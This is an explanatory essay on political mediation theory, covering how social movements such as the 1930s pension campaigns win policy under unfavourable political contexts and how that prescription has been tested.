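# Movement strategy when the political context is unfavourable

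## What makes a political context unfavourable?

Political mediation theory is an account of when social movements change government policy. Edwin Amenta, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, has developed it with colleagues since the early 1990s, largely by studying American campaigns for old-age pensions in the 1930s and 1940s. Its premise is that movements rarely change policy by their own strength. Officials make the decisions, so the effect of a march, a lawsuit or an election campaign depends on who those officials are and what rules they work under.

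When a movement wants a law but few officials will act on it, its members can keep informing and persuading until politics turns their way, or they can try to make officials worse off if they don't act. Amenta, Halfmann and Young (1999), in *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, argued that limited protest is enough in favourable contexts and that less favourable ones require more assertive action. This prescription now matters to AI safety advocates, who press for limits on AI development because of the severe harm advanced systems could do. Nobody can follow or test it without being able to tell a favourable context from an unfavourable one, which takes more than asking whether the government is friendly.

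### What movements are after

A movement, or challenger, consists of organisations that mobilise ordinary citizens for sustained political action because they lack routine access to power. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of the research, excludes business and professional bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members already have that access. The definition does not depend on tactics, so movements can include groups that only lobby and sue as well as groups that block roads.

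A movement seeks collective benefits, which are gains, usually won through policy, that reach everyone it speaks for, whether or not they took part. A pension law, for example, pays people who never went to a meeting. Researchers have come to prefer measuring these benefits to measuring "success", because a movement can fail to win a sweeping programme and still help its people considerably, or get what it asked for and change very little. Benefits also differ in how long they last. A symbolic gesture is soon over, whereas a law administered by an agency keeps providing benefits until somebody acts to stop it. The right to vote is more valuable still, because it makes everything the group does afterwards more effective.

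A movement's political context is all the conditions outside its control that determine how readily government will act on its demands. The context is unfavourable when the regime is hostile or indifferent to the movement's goals, or when no supportive agency can act on them. The regime is the parties and officials currently in power, and in this literature the word does not imply dictatorship. Executives, legislators, administrators and judges decide whether to act on the movement's demands. A venue is any body that can make a binding decision on the issue, such as a legislature, an agency, a court, a state or a foreign government.

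### Obstacles that last and obstacles that pass

Some of these conditions outlast several generations of activists, and the most persistent is the restriction of democratic rights. Officials who don't have to fear a group's votes can ignore or repress it at little risk. Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, give the example of the Populists, an American farmers' movement that spread from Texas across the South from 1887, when southern turnout was still close to that of the rest of the country. Southern Democrats then passed voting restrictions, state by state, that stood until the 1960s. Between 1892 and 1895 the Populists did better at the polls where the restrictions had not yet taken hold. By the end of the century, the restrictions were in place across the region and the movement had collapsed. Other factors also hurt the Populists, including their decision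 to back the Democratic candidate for president in 1896.

State old-age pensions provide firmer evidence. *What Drives Progressive Policy?* (Amenta and Elliott, 2019) compares pensions in 48 states in 1936–38 and 1947–49, judging each state's generosity against its income and share of elderly people. The two obstacles it considers are the denial of voting rights, found in the 11 states of the former Confederacy, and the dominance of patronage parties, which hold their supporters with individual favours and so have little use for general programmes that compete for the same money. The study finds that the absence of both obstacles was a necessary condition for generous pensions in both periods, and that each of the ten least generous states had at least one of them. The condition is closer to "almost always necessary", because Pennsylvania had patronage parties and still narrowly qualified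 as generous in the early period.

Electoral rules last about as long. Where the candidate with the most votes takes the whole seat, a new party has little chance, so American movements have mostly had to try to influence the two existing parties. Amenta and Young cite a historical sample of American challengers in which no new party won new benefits and four out of five collapsed. In some western states, voters can bypass the legislature and pass a law directly through a citizens' initiative. Colorado's pension movement used one in 1936 to win a minimum of $45 a month for people over 60. Well-resourced interests can use initiatives too, as California's real-estate industry did to cut taxes. A third lasting feature is the number of veto points, where one person or body can block a proposal.

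Agencies change more slowly than governments but faster than constitutions. An agency with a mission, some authority and career staff who believe in the work can draft proposals, supply information to allies and sometimes deliver a benefit without a new law. Amenta and colleagues cite earlier research on US Labor Department affirmative action rules, which benefited Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians even though the organisations representing them had put little effort into getting the rules. White ethnic groups campaigned for inclusion but failed because of how policymakers perceived them, which made the same department an unfavourable venue for them.

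A single election can change the partisan regime. Northern Democrats swept the congressional elections of 1934, and the Social Security Act followed in August 1935. After the 1938 elections, a conservative coalition of Republicans and southern Democrats dominated Congress, and the opportunity for new social legislation had largely passed. Party labels are an imperfect guide to how legislators will vote, since southern Democrats belonged to Roosevelt's party but voted conservatively on his social programmes.

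The same government can also be helpful to some movements and unfavourable to others, depending on the issue they work on. According to Amenta and colleagues, movements of any kind struggle on issues that are tied to the main divisions in national politics, involve a great deal of money or power, concern the military, or are already the subject of very strong public opinion.

### Hostile, indifferent and blocked officials

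Suppose that people living downstream of several chemical plants want a state law requiring the plants to publish what they discharge. The governor is hostile, meaning that she opposes the goal. She believes the law would drive the plants out of the state and has promised to veto it. A senator from a dry county far from the river is indifferent, because no constituent has ever raised the matter with him and nothing he wants depends on it. A member of the lower house is sympathetic but blocked. She grew up on the river and wrote the bill herself, but the chair of her committee will not schedule a vote.

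The three cases look much the same to the people affected, because no law results from any of them, but they call for different responses. Information might be enough to move the senator, or he might need a reason of his own to care. The governor already has the information. The member who wrote the bill doesn't need persuading, and if the movement campaigned to punish her at the next election, it would lose its best ally. Pressure would be better directed at the committee chair.

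It is hard to tell whether an official is blocked or indifferent, because indifferent officials find it convenient to claim they are blocked. How officials use the powers they hold alone is better evidence than what they say. They can sponsor the bill, question the agency in public or trade a favour for the missing vote. An official who has done none of this over several years probably cares less than they claim.

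### Open at one stage, closed at the next

Researchers commonly divide policymaking into four stages: an issue reaches the agenda, someone settles the content of a bill, the bill passes, and officials implement it, often for decades and often in another venue. Each stage has its own gatekeepers, so a context can be favourable at one stage and unfavourable at the next.

Pensions in 1939 show why the attention an issue gets is a poor measure of how favourable the political context is. Amenta and Elliott describe how pensions returned to the national agenda for reasons that only partly involved the movement. The Roosevelt administration blamed the recession on payroll taxes that were not yet funding benefits, Republicans wanted to stop a scheduled rise in those taxes, and the pension movement wanted to replace the existing programmes altogether. A Senate bill proposed $40 a month, which was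 about the median of what the public favoured and twice the average payment at the time. The bill failed, and Congress instead raised its matching payments to $20 a month per person, which encouraged willing states to pay more but did not require the others to.

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, would not have passed if there had been one more Republican senator. During implementation, part of the decision moved to the states. Whether a state accepted the law's support for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, came to depend heavily on which party controlled the state.

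Researchers have found that protest is most influential at the agenda stage. Amenta and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why its influence then declines. Protest may be a limited strategy, or the organisations and slogans that mobilise people may be of little help in drafting laws, counting legislators' votes and enforcing the laws that pass.

### Blocking a law and passing one

A bill in the United States needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president, and then has to survive the courts. As an essay in Boston Review (2025) puts it, "Every checkpoint is, in effect, a veto", and the United States has unusually many of them. A single chamber can also block a president's nominee. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* recounts how Senate Republicans refused in 2016 even to hold a hearing for President Obama's Supreme Court nominee.

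Amenta and Young disagreed with some scholars who thought this scattering of power helped movements by giving them more points of access to government. Groups with established power usually have the laws they want and need only defend them, while a challenger typically needs a new law, programme or agency. Having many points of access helps a movement block a change, but a movement seeking change can be defeated at any of them.

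Amenta (2022), in *Why U.S. Conservative Movements Are Winning*, uses this difference to help explain why conservative movements have gained ground in American policy in recent decades while progressive ones have lost it. The pattern is surprising because the conservative gains are unpopular, progressive movements oppose them, and they get worse mainstream press coverage. Amenta's explanation is mainly institutional. Progressive movements need national legislation, which features of the political system hinder. The same features give Republican officials leverage over the legislative process even when they are out of power. Electoral institutions also let Republicans govern without winning a majority of voters.

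Beyond veto points, Amenta argues that conservative movements have had a more effective partner in their party than progressive movements have had in theirs. The conservative movements' party has moved further right, rejected democratic norms, built a stronger shared identity among its supporters and allied itself with groups whose demands conflict less with one another. Amenta adds that conservative movements benefit from a partisan media machine with no progressive equivalent. The legal scholars Fishkin and Pozen (2018) separately support the point about norms, arguing in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* that since at least the mid-1990s Republican officeholders have been more likely than Democratic ones to strain unwritten rules of government, though both parties have done so. Highsmith, Sen and Thelen argue in *Off Balance* that the unusually strong veto powers of federal judges,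 combined with other features of American politics, tilt outcomes in a conservative direction.

It is hard to say how much of the conservative advantage comes from the ease of blocking, because so many causes favour the same side. Some conservative gains, such as tax cuts, required new laws. Veto points also help whoever is defending existing law. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress but still failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Repeal would have taken health coverage from more than 20 million people. By then the law's supporters were the ones defending, and they needed to win at only one veto point. So how unfavourable a context is depends partly on what a movement is asking for. Under the same regime, a group that needs a statute is worse placed than a group that wants to prevent one.

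### Growing without winning

Conditions that help a movement recruit may not help it win, although early research assumed they would. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) used American data from 1955 to 1985 to test whether the same conditions predicted civil rights protest, the founding of black advocacy organisations, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights, their measure of policy. There was more of all three under Democratic presidents, but the predictors otherwise overlapped little. Each additional black member of Congress, for instance, was associated with about 15% less protest, perhaps because ordinary politics had started to look more promising. Visible cues such as attention from the president or the press seemed to draw activists into protesting or organising, but did not predict spending. The evidence is thin, since it consists of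 31 yearly observations and measures policy by the budget of one small commission, and Meyer and Minkoff describe several of the results as provisional.

An unfavourable context can even help a movement recruit. In earlier work on the American movement against nuclear weapons, Meyer found that activists reached the widest audiences when government policy looked most aggressive and institutional routes seemed closed, which is also when they were least likely to get the policies they wanted. A surge of new members may therefore be a sign of an unfavourable context.

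The campaign for women's suffrage in the American states shows a similar gap. Cornwall and colleagues (2007), in *Signals or Mixed Signals*, estimated separately what led suffragists to organise in a state and what led a chamber of its legislature to pass a suffrage bill. Under the same conditions, suffragists responded to openings as they perceived them, while legislators, who were looking after their careers, acted when they judged the suffragists to be politically powerful or when wider social change signalled a demand for reform.

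A promise that attracts members to a movement can sometimes also lose it votes. The Townsend Plan, the largest pension organisation of the 1930s, promised $200 a month to almost every American over 60 who was not working, and by early 1936 it had about 1.5 million members in some 8,000 clubs. Amenta and colleagues note that it could not present coherent testimony to Congress. When its allies sponsored a bill with more modest payments, opponents used the $200 figure to turn the public against it.

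## Why would a hostile government call for stronger pressure?

*The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, a study of the pension campaign in California, recommends limited pressure when the political context is favourable and more assertive action when it is not. According to a 2010 review by Amenta and colleagues, limited or symbolic protest will probably be enough if the regime supports the movement and the career officials who handle the issue are professional and also support it. Otherwise the movement has to be more assertive.

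Crossing the two contexts with the two strategies gives four predictions.

| | Limited pressure | Assertive action |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable context | Probably enough to win benefits | Can win benefits, but the extra pressure is unnecessary |
| Unfavourable context | Probably fails | Can win benefits, with no guarantee |

The claims in the two rows differ in strength. Limited pressure is supposed to be sufficient under a friendly government, while assertive action is only supposed to be necessary under a hostile one. A movement facing a hostile government can therefore follow the advice and still lose, because the failure of mild pressure doesn't imply that strong pressure will work.

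The prediction for assertive action in a favourable context is an inference. If mild pressure is enough, more is unnecessary and might also do harm, for instance by turning an ally into an opponent.

All four predictions depend on the movement already having some size. Amenta and colleagues hold that political influence in any democracy requires both fairly large numbers of committed people and claims that outsiders find plausible. Forty activists are still too few to use the table, even if they have a clever plan to unseat a senator.

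### Why officials would act at all

In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb complains that many studies show a correlation between a movement's actions and a government's decisions but don't explain how one leads to the other. He adds that after two decades of work on political opportunities, scholars knew for sure only that some opportunities matter sometimes. A correlation alone is of little use to someone planning a campaign, because they can't tell from it whether their own case resembles the ones in the data.

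According to Amenta and colleagues, elected politicians want to be re-elected and to act on their party's principles and their own values, while bureaucrats want support for their agency's mission. In this account, a movement gains influence when these officials come to see that it could help or hinder their goals, for example by bringing new voters into a party's coalition or raising an agency's standing.

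A legislator who already agrees with the movement may like fifty bills but have time to fight for only five. A petition with many signatures from her district gives her a reason to make this bill one of the five, and something to show colleagues who ask why she is bothering. The movement doesn't need to threaten her, because helping it already fits her goals.

The same petition has little effect on a legislator who opposes the bill. He already knew that some people disagree with him, and he may guess that most of them voted for his opponent last time. He will act only if refusing becomes worse for him than conceding, so the movement needs to be able to take away something he values or offer something he can't easily get elsewhere.

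As Amenta and colleagues use the term, assertive action changes an official's chances of gaining or keeping something valuable, often the official's position. Sanctions can therefore be gains as well as losses. For example, a movement can promise volunteers to a politician in a close race or to the challenger. The two promises may have much the same effect on the politician if the politician believes both.

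An electoral threat does not work on every official. A governor in her last permitted term has no seat to protect. Some officials would rather lose an election than give up their principles. Agency staff and judges with secure tenure never face the voters, so the threat can reach them only through the politicians who appoint them or set their budgets. In each case the movement would have to find something else the official values, and there may be nothing it can affect.

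### Ranking tactics by what officials stand to lose

Scholars of social movements have usually sorted tactics into disruptive ones, such as sit-ins and blockades, and "assimilative" ones, such as lobbying, lawsuits and election campaigns, which work through ordinary institutions. Many have assumed that disruptive tactics are stronger. Amenta and colleagues drop the distinction and rank tactics by assertiveness, meaning how strong a sanction a tactic attaches to an official's decision.

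Tactics rank differently on this scale. Occupying a politician's office disrupts a day's work and perhaps embarrasses the politician, while organising enough voters to defeat that politician ends a career. According to the review, politicians are much more afraid of being voted out. A lawful and rather dull programme of registering voters and endorsing candidates can therefore be more assertive than an illegal occupation that leads the evening news.

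A disruptive action can still be highly assertive. A strike that closes a port carries a heavy sanction if it turns every business that uses the port against the governor, as it may. But inconveniencing the public is different from harming the official. A motorway blockade may greatly inconvenience drivers while doing the official almost no harm, especially if the drivers blame the activists.

Amenta and colleagues also cite a distinction between two kinds of protest. Protesters can threaten an institution by withholding their cooperation, or they can try to persuade bystanders by demonstrating peacefully in large numbers. Either way, they hope for a quick response. Electoral work is slower because it seeks lasting leverage over people who will hold office for years. It also requires a different kind of organisation. The review cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who argues that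 American groups need members spread widely across the country because Congress represents districts. An advocacy group with a Washington office and a mailing list often can't meet that requirement, and a member of Congress who has no organised opponents at home has little to fear from it.

American movements have commonly put this pressure on individual candidates, helping friends and opposing enemies based on their voting records or campaign promises. They have tended to avoid tying themselves to one party, partly to keep their membership broad. Influence over a party's platform is less useful than it may seem, because the platform does not bind the party's candidates for Congress.

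In their review, Amenta and colleagues conceded that scholars had often claimed that movements' electoral activity had influence but had rarely demonstrated it. Ranking tactics by sanction explains why electoral pressure should work on hostile officials, but a movement still has to show that it can sway voters.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the jump from mild to strong pressure easier to see. What follows is an illustration and not Amenta's model, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that an official concedes to a movement whenever

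b + p × s ≥ c

Here b is the benefit the official gets from conceding regardless of pressure, p is the chance that the movement's sanction takes effect if the official refuses, s is the size of that sanction, and c is the cost of conceding, such as angry donors or a betrayed principle. All except p are in the same arbitrary units.

A friendly official has b = 2 and c = 3, and so falls short of conceding by 1. A hostile official has b = 1 and c = 9, and falls short by 8. The movement can choose a petition, a weak electoral campaign or a strong one.

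| Action | p | s | p × s | Friendly official (c = 3) | Hostile official (c = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3, concedes | 1 + 1 = 2, refuses |
| Weak electoral campaign | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 2 + 5 = 7, concedes | 1 + 5 = 6, refuses |
| Strong electoral campaign | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 2 + 10 = 12, concedes | 1 + 10 = 11, concedes |

The petition wins as much from the friendly official as the strong campaign does, so limited pressure is enough in a favourable context. With the hostile official, the weak campaign carries five times the expected sanction of the petition but also wins nothing. Pressure on him works only once p reaches 0.4. A movement that responds to hostility by being a little more assertive may therefore do no better than one that keeps sending petitions, despite the extra effort.

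A threat's credibility matters as much as its severity. Suppose activists threaten the hostile official with a sanction five times as bad as losing his seat (s = 100), but he thinks it has a one in twenty chance of happening. The expected sanction is 5, the same as for the weak campaign, so he refuses.

He also has to believe that conceding would make him safer at the next election. If the movement's supporters would work against him whatever he did, the threat gives him no reason to change his vote. A movement that can't call off its supporters therefore has less leverage than its size suggests. Suppose the strong campaign has a 0.5 chance of unseating him if he refuses and still a 0.3 chance if he concedes. Conceding then lowers his risk by only 0.2, which is worth 4, and 1 + 4 is well short of 9.

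Indifferent officials take less pressure to move than hostile ones. Suppose one has b = 0 and c = 2. The petition, worth 1, fails to move her, but the weak campaign, worth 5, succeeds. It would be a mistake to plan for the hostile official's threshold of 8 when most of the legislature has a threshold of 2.

Veto points make matters worse. Suppose the movement can afford one strong campaign, and splitting the money between two districts halves the pressure, p, in each. It can win over one hostile official by spending everything in one district, but splitting the money wins over neither. If its bill needs both officials, it cannot pass however the movement divides the money.

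The illustration treats c, what the official loses by conceding, as fixed, but pressure can raise it, as when an official fears looking weak. It also assumes that the movement knows the numbers, but p is the official's private estimate, and activists have to guess at it.

That guesswork may be hardest under a hostile government. Halfmann (2014), who co-wrote the California article, describes political mediation as the study of "strategies in contexts" and asks what allows a movement to fit its strategy to its context. He cites Kenneth Andrews's finding that adaptability comes from strong leadership, structure and resources, and Holly McCammon's finding that it comes from continuous activism, tension within the movement and a diverse constituency. Halfmann suggests that the setting may matter too, because activists probably get better information where policymaking is open and visible and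 where they have many allies in high positions. If he is right, a movement under a hostile government needs the more demanding strategy but has fewer insiders to tell it what officials are worried about.

### What assertive action cannot replace

The table of four predictions might suggest that a movement can make up for bad politics by pushing harder. For large demands, Amenta and colleagues say something much less encouraging. A national movement in the United States with far-reaching goals is likely to need all of the following at once:

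- a favourable partisan context
- an issue that is already on the political agenda
- a high level of organisation and mobilisation
- credible claims, aimed at both elites and the general public
- plausible assertive action, such as an electoral strategy that punishes opponents and helps friends

The list of conditions includes both assertive action and a favourable partisan context. The movement therefore needs the electoral threat even when its allies are in power, and the threat is unlikely to be enough when they are not. The reviewers expect the same to hold for attempts to win voting or civil rights. They also cite Marco Giugni, another scholar of movement outcomes, who argues that major change also requires public opinion to favour the movement.

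This is consistent with the claim that limited pressure is enough in a favourable context, because the two statements concern demands of different sizes. Smaller gains, such as getting an issue onto the agenda or enlarging an existing programme, seem to require few conditions. A far-reaching law is a serious burden even for a sympathetic official, because it takes time and money and makes enemies of powerful people.

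A far-reaching law illustrates this, again with invented numbers. For the friendly official, the law has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 12. The petition brings her total to 5, so she does nothing, while the strong campaign brings it to 14, so she acts. For the hostile official, the benefit is still 1 and the cost rises to 30. Even if he were certain to lose his seat (p = 1, s = 20), his total would reach only 21. He would rather lose his seat than act, and an electoral campaign can't take anything more from him.

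Under a hostile government, the advice to apply stronger pressure is best read as advice about winning modest gains. A movement with larger aims could target a friendlier venue or try to replace the officials it can't persuade. An electoral campaign that fails to pressure an official into conceding can still help by removing that official from office.

It is uncertain how far movements can influence elections. Amenta and colleagues report Andrews's finding that the election of black candidates across Mississippi's counties depended significantly on the strength of the local civil rights movement. But they also cite research on the Christian Right in which the openness of the parties' nomination procedures explained more of the variation in election results between states than support for the movement did. The recruiting messages of the Ku Klux Klan and the Townsend Plan worked against them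 in politics. The Klan's message drew a sharp line between "us" and "them", which limited its influence on elections.

The list of conditions also affects how much credit a movement deserves when a major law passes. The review leaves open whether mobilisation is a minor, replaceable factor or whether mobilisation and assertive action are both necessary. In the first case, movements will rarely make much difference to large changes, while in the second they make a great deal of difference, even though neither mobilisation nor assertive action could have succeeded without help from the political context.

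### Disruption in unstable times

Piven and Cloward (1977) made an older and more combative argument that also ties a movement's influence to the state of politics. Their book, *Poor People's Movements*, covers four American movements: the unemployed in the Great Depression, the industrial workers whose strikes created a new federation of unions, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare recipients who organised in the 1960s. They concluded that these movements won their concessions through mass defiance, including large strikes by workers and mass civil disobedience by black Americans.

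Amenta and colleagues count this as a form of political mediation because the effect depends on timing. Disruption by poor people leads governments to spend more when elections are unstable. According to *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critical essay on the book, the reasoning is that vulnerable leaders may grant concessions to keep social order and their own legitimacy. In the illustration, instability raises p. A small shift in votes can remove a leader with a fragile majority, so unrest that a secure leader would wait out becomes dangerous.

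Cloward and Piven's own plan for welfare reform shows that the contrast between disruptive and conventional tactics can fit a real campaign poorly. *The Weight of the Poor*, published in The Nation, proposed registering everyone eligible for welfare and helping existing recipients claim their full benefits. Welfare offices kept their rolls low partly by not telling people about their rights, so a surge in valid claims would overwhelm the agencies and strain public budgets. Cloward and Piven expected the resulting crisis to push the federal government into creating a new programme to distribute income. The tactic consisted of filling in forms and didn't require anyone to block a road or break a law, but it was meant to impose a severe sanction on the officials who had to find the money.

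Amenta's group disagrees outright with Piven and Cloward about organisation. Amenta's conditions for far-reaching change include a high level of organisation, and an electoral threat is hard to imagine without it, since somebody has to keep lists of supporters and turn them out on election day. Piven and Cloward thought that building formal membership organisations usually weakened a movement. In their view, leaders became entrenched and grew close to the elites they were supposed to fight, and the militancy that had produced the concessions faded. Most of the organisations collapsed anyway once the unrest subsided. The industrial unions lasted, but Piven and Cloward attributed this to their position in mass-production industries, an advantage that most poor people don't have.

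The two sides probably disagree partly because they studied different groups. Pensioners could vote in large numbers and had good reason to keep doing so. Black southerners whom state governments kept from voting could not threaten politicians with defeat at the polls, and refusing to cooperate was one of the few ways they could put pressure on anyone. Disruption may be the most assertive action available to such a group, even if an electoral campaign would be more assertive for a group that could choose either.

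Critics also accused the movements in the book of provoking a backlash. In an introduction to the 1979 paperback, Piven and Cloward accepted that the labour struggles of the mid-1930s had helped produce a corporate-led reaction from 1938, and that black protest had helped produce another in the 1970s. They replied that no struggle over important interests could avoid conflict, and that it made more sense to ask whether a movement had gained or lost ground on balance. Its gains, they argued, "must be judged by what was possible". This standard is fair for a movement that has ended, but it is less helpful to organisers deciding whether to call a strike next month, who need to know in advance how others will react.

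The strike wave of 1946–47 was the largest in American history, and Congress responded with the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* faults Piven and Cloward for recognising the law as a serious defeat but ignoring its connection to the strikes. The episode fits the ranking by sanction fairly well. The strikes cost employers a great deal, but legislators who already disliked unions could gain by punishing them.

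Electoral instability is also different from hostility, and a movement can face one without the other. A hostile government meets Amenta's condition for assertive action even if its majority is safe, but it meets Piven and Cloward's condition for disruption to succeed only if it fears losing the next election. Assertive action is still the prescription against a safe majority, because limited pressure will probably fail, but there is much less reason to expect it to work. A campaign that has an even chance of unseating a hostile official in a marginal district might have one chance in four in a safe one. That is the difference between the strong and weak campaigns in the worked example, though here the activists would have done the same work in both districts.

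## Has the prescription held up when tested?

Most of the research that supports political mediation doesn't test the prescription. It tests a broader idea, that a movement's influence depends on its political context, and that could be true even if the advice to press hostile officials harder were wrong. It is easy to run three claims together here:

- The difficulty claim: movements win less in unfavourable contexts than in favourable ones.
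- The added-value claim: assertive action improves a movement's chances by more in unfavourable contexts than in favourable ones.
- The necessity claim: in unfavourable contexts, movements win only if they use assertive action.

Some invented success rates show how these differ. They compare a world where the prescription is right with one where the main rival view is right and protest mainly amplifies support that a movement already has among politicians and the public.

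| | Favourable context, limited pressure | Favourable context, assertive action | Unfavourable context, limited pressure | Unfavourable context, assertive action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription right | 60% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Amplification view right | 30% | 70% | 0% | 10% |

The difficulty and necessity claims hold whether the prescription or the amplification view is right, and only the added-value claim distinguishes the two. If the prescription is right, assertive action adds 20 points in the unfavourable context and 5 in the favourable one. If the amplification view is right, it adds 10 points in the unfavourable context and 40 in the favourable one.

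A movement stuck with a hostile regime should use assertive action whether the prescription or the amplification view is right, because limited pressure wins nothing. The dispute matters more to a movement that can choose when or where to make its main effort. If the prescription is right, it should put limited pressure on sympathetic governments and concentrate its effort on hostile ones. If the amplification view is right, it should wait until its allies take office and then push as hard as it can.

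A study showing that movements do better when their allies hold power can't distinguish between the two views, because both predict that result. A proper test needs evidence on all four combinations of strategy and context, which few studies have.

### Pensions in California and in 48 states

*The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest* tested the prescription on the Townsend Plan in 1930s and 1940s California, where the organisation began. The movement's impact on the state's pensions varied with the political context, as the prescription predicts. The study combined a historical account with regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It also used a "similar systems" comparison, in which researchers choose cases that are alike in most respects so that they can more easily trace a difference in outcome to the few things that differ.

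The design bears on all three claims because it directly compares strategy with context. But the study covers only one state, which had few changes of regime, and each coincided with other changes, such as economic recovery or war. The study therefore provides better evidence that the theory fits what happened in California than that a different strategy would have produced a different result.

Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005), in *Age for Leisure?*, examined two outcomes across the states: payments under Old Age Assistance, the joint federal and state programme that was then the main support for older people, and a 1939 US Senate vote on generous pensions. They also controlled for public opinion. A popular cause may attract both a large movement and willing politicians, so without this control the movement could get credit for something voters wanted anyway. The pension movement still had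 a direct influence on both outcomes. In a later review, Amenta and colleagues reported that having legislators endorsed by the Townsend Plan in office significantly raised spending on old-age programmes, and that senators' willingness to vote for the pension bill depended partly on electoral action.

The vote in question was probably the one of 12 July 1939, recorded in Voteview's *76th Congress > Senate > Vote 61*. Joshua Lee, an Oklahoma Democrat, proposed to drop the requirement for state contributions and have the federal government pay $40 a month to every citizen of 60 or over who had no paid work. The Senate rejected this by 55 votes to 16. If that was the vote, electoral action may have influenced some senators, but the movement was still 20 votes short of a majority of those voting.

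The finding on spending has a different weakness. Endorsed legislators may have raised pensions because they feared losing the movement's support, or they may have been sincere supporters whom the movement helped elect. The electoral work would have been effective either way, but only the first explanation would show that pressure can work on an official who would rather refuse.

### Looking for combinations

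The prescription is about how factors combine, whereas regression is good at estimating each factor's separate effect. The 2005 study therefore also used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that are associated with success.

A researcher using QCA first decides whether each condition is present in each case. In the "fuzzy" version, a case can also be partly in, with a score between 0 and 1. The researcher then lists every possible combination of conditions in a "truth table", notes which combinations, or "recipes", go with the outcome, and uses logic to remove conditions that make no difference. If well-organised movements won generous pensions both in states with a strong labour agency and in otherwise identical states without one, the agency drops out of the recipe. Each remaining recipe is scored from 0 to 1 on consistency, which is how reliably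 cases that fit it show the outcome, and on coverage, which is how much of the outcome it accounts for.

Amenta and Elliott put the theory's prediction for the pension states in this form:

no obstacles AND mobilised movement AND (assertive action OR Democratic regime OR strong agency) → generous pensions

The obstacles are the denial of voting rights and the dominance of patronage parties. Under the formula, a well-organised movement can win with the support of a Democratic regime or a strong agency. If it has neither, it needs assertive action instead.

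Amenta and Elliott repeated the QCA from the 2005 study, which had identified 13 generous states, and found the results mostly held up. They then ran a more detailed analysis that separated the early years from the late ones and added public opinion as a condition. A state counted as more in than out of the "Democratic" set if Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers of the legislature in over 30% of the years. They measured mobilisation by the number of Townsend clubs per congressional district. They measured assertive action in the early years by the share of a state's members of Congress who won in 1936 with the Townsend Plan's endorsement, with a dividing line of 15%.

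The four combinations of conditions found for 1936–38 together cover 81% of the outcome, with a consistency of 0.91. All four require the absence of obstacles.

| What else the recipe contains | States that fit it |
|---|---|
| Strong agency, no assertive action | Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts, Nevada, New Hampshire |
| Strong agency, Democratic regime, weak public support | Arizona, Idaho, Utah, Washington |
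| Mobilised movement, assertive action, no Democratic regime | California, Maine, North Dakota, Oregon, South Dakota, Wisconsin |
| Public support, assertive action, no Democratic regime | Maine, Minnesota, Oregon |

This is close to what the added-value claim predicts. Assertive action appears only in the recipes for states that Democrats did not control. The recipes that contain it are somewhat less reliable, with a consistency of about 0.86, compared with 0.94 or more for the two that contain a strong agency. That fits the theory's claim that assertive action can win benefits in an unfavourable context but may not.

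Amenta and Elliott assumed in their analysis that a Democratic regime could only help, so the absence of one should normally drop out of a recipe. It stayed in, which suggests that at least one Democratic state with a similarly active movement failed to become generous, although the formula predicts success there.

The measures are also rougher than the recipes suggest. A state without a Democratic regime might have had Republican leaders who opposed pensions, Republican leaders who rather liked them, or a divided government. Colorado counts as having no assertive action in these years, even though its pension movement had just bypassed the legislature with a citizens' initiative. Amenta and Elliott acknowledge this and report that leaving Colorado out changes little. They also counted any combination found in even one state. The recipe that combines public support with assertive action picks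 up only one state, Minnesota, that no other recipe covers.

Kansas is an awkward case for the necessity claim because it paid generous pensions in 1936–38 with none of the inside or outside forces that were supposed to produce them. Amenta and Elliott suggest that their measures may have missed some relevant pressure, since a group called the People's Annuity Plan was demanding $25 a week there and three candidates for governor in 1938 called for higher pensions. Amenta and Elliott may be right, but if researchers can always re-examine an exception and find the force that seemed to be missing, no exception will ever count against the theory.

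The ten least generous states don't show whether assertive action is necessary either. There was no assertive action in any of them, but each also had at least one obstacle, so nobody can tell whether such action would have made a difference.

By 1947–49 the pattern had changed. Eleven of the 17 states that were generous early on still were, and three of the four recipes for this period combine early generosity with a movement that had stayed mobilised. Two of those three also include the absence of assertive action. Keeping a good pension apparently took organisation but not an electoral threat, as one would expect if defending a benefit is easier than winning one. Only one recipe contains assertive action, which Amenta and Elliott now measured by citizens' initiatives on pensions. It also requires a Democratic regime and public support, and it fits just one state, Oklahoma, with a consistency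 of 0.67. The little evidence for assertive action in this period therefore comes from a favourable context, as the amplification view predicts, but one state is too few to test that view.

### Fifteen organisations of homeless people

Cress and Snow (2000), in *The Outcomes of Homeless Mobilization*, used QCA to compare 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. The dataset, which Thiem documents in *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations*, records whether each organisation was viable, used disruptive tactics, had sympathetic allies, had support from the city, and could explain both what the problem was and what would solve it. The outcomes are whether it won representation, resources, rights and relief.

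The study would be good evidence for the prescription to press harder in unfavourable contexts if disruption won benefits for organisations that had neither allies nor city support. If disruption worked only alongside allies, it was amplifying support that already existed. Amenta and colleagues list the study among those that test strategies in different contexts, but they conclude from it that a movement has to identify a problem convincingly and offer a credible solution to affect policy. That conclusion gives no reason to count the study in favour of the prescription.

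It would be a weak test in any case, because disruptive tactics are not necessarily assertive and the sample is small. Six yes-or-no conditions make 64 possible combinations, so with 15 organisations, at least 49 combinations have no cases.

### Forty-seven out of fifty

The broadest count of the evidence, the 2010 review by Amenta and colleagues, covers 45 articles published between 2001 and 2009 in four leading sociology journals and a specialist journal on movements. The articles examined 54 movements or movement organisations and reported at least one positive effect for 50 of them. For 47 of the 50, the size of the effect depended on other factors. The most common was the partisan context, which mattered for 18 movements. The mix of tactics mattered for 11, and the stage of the legislative process for 6.

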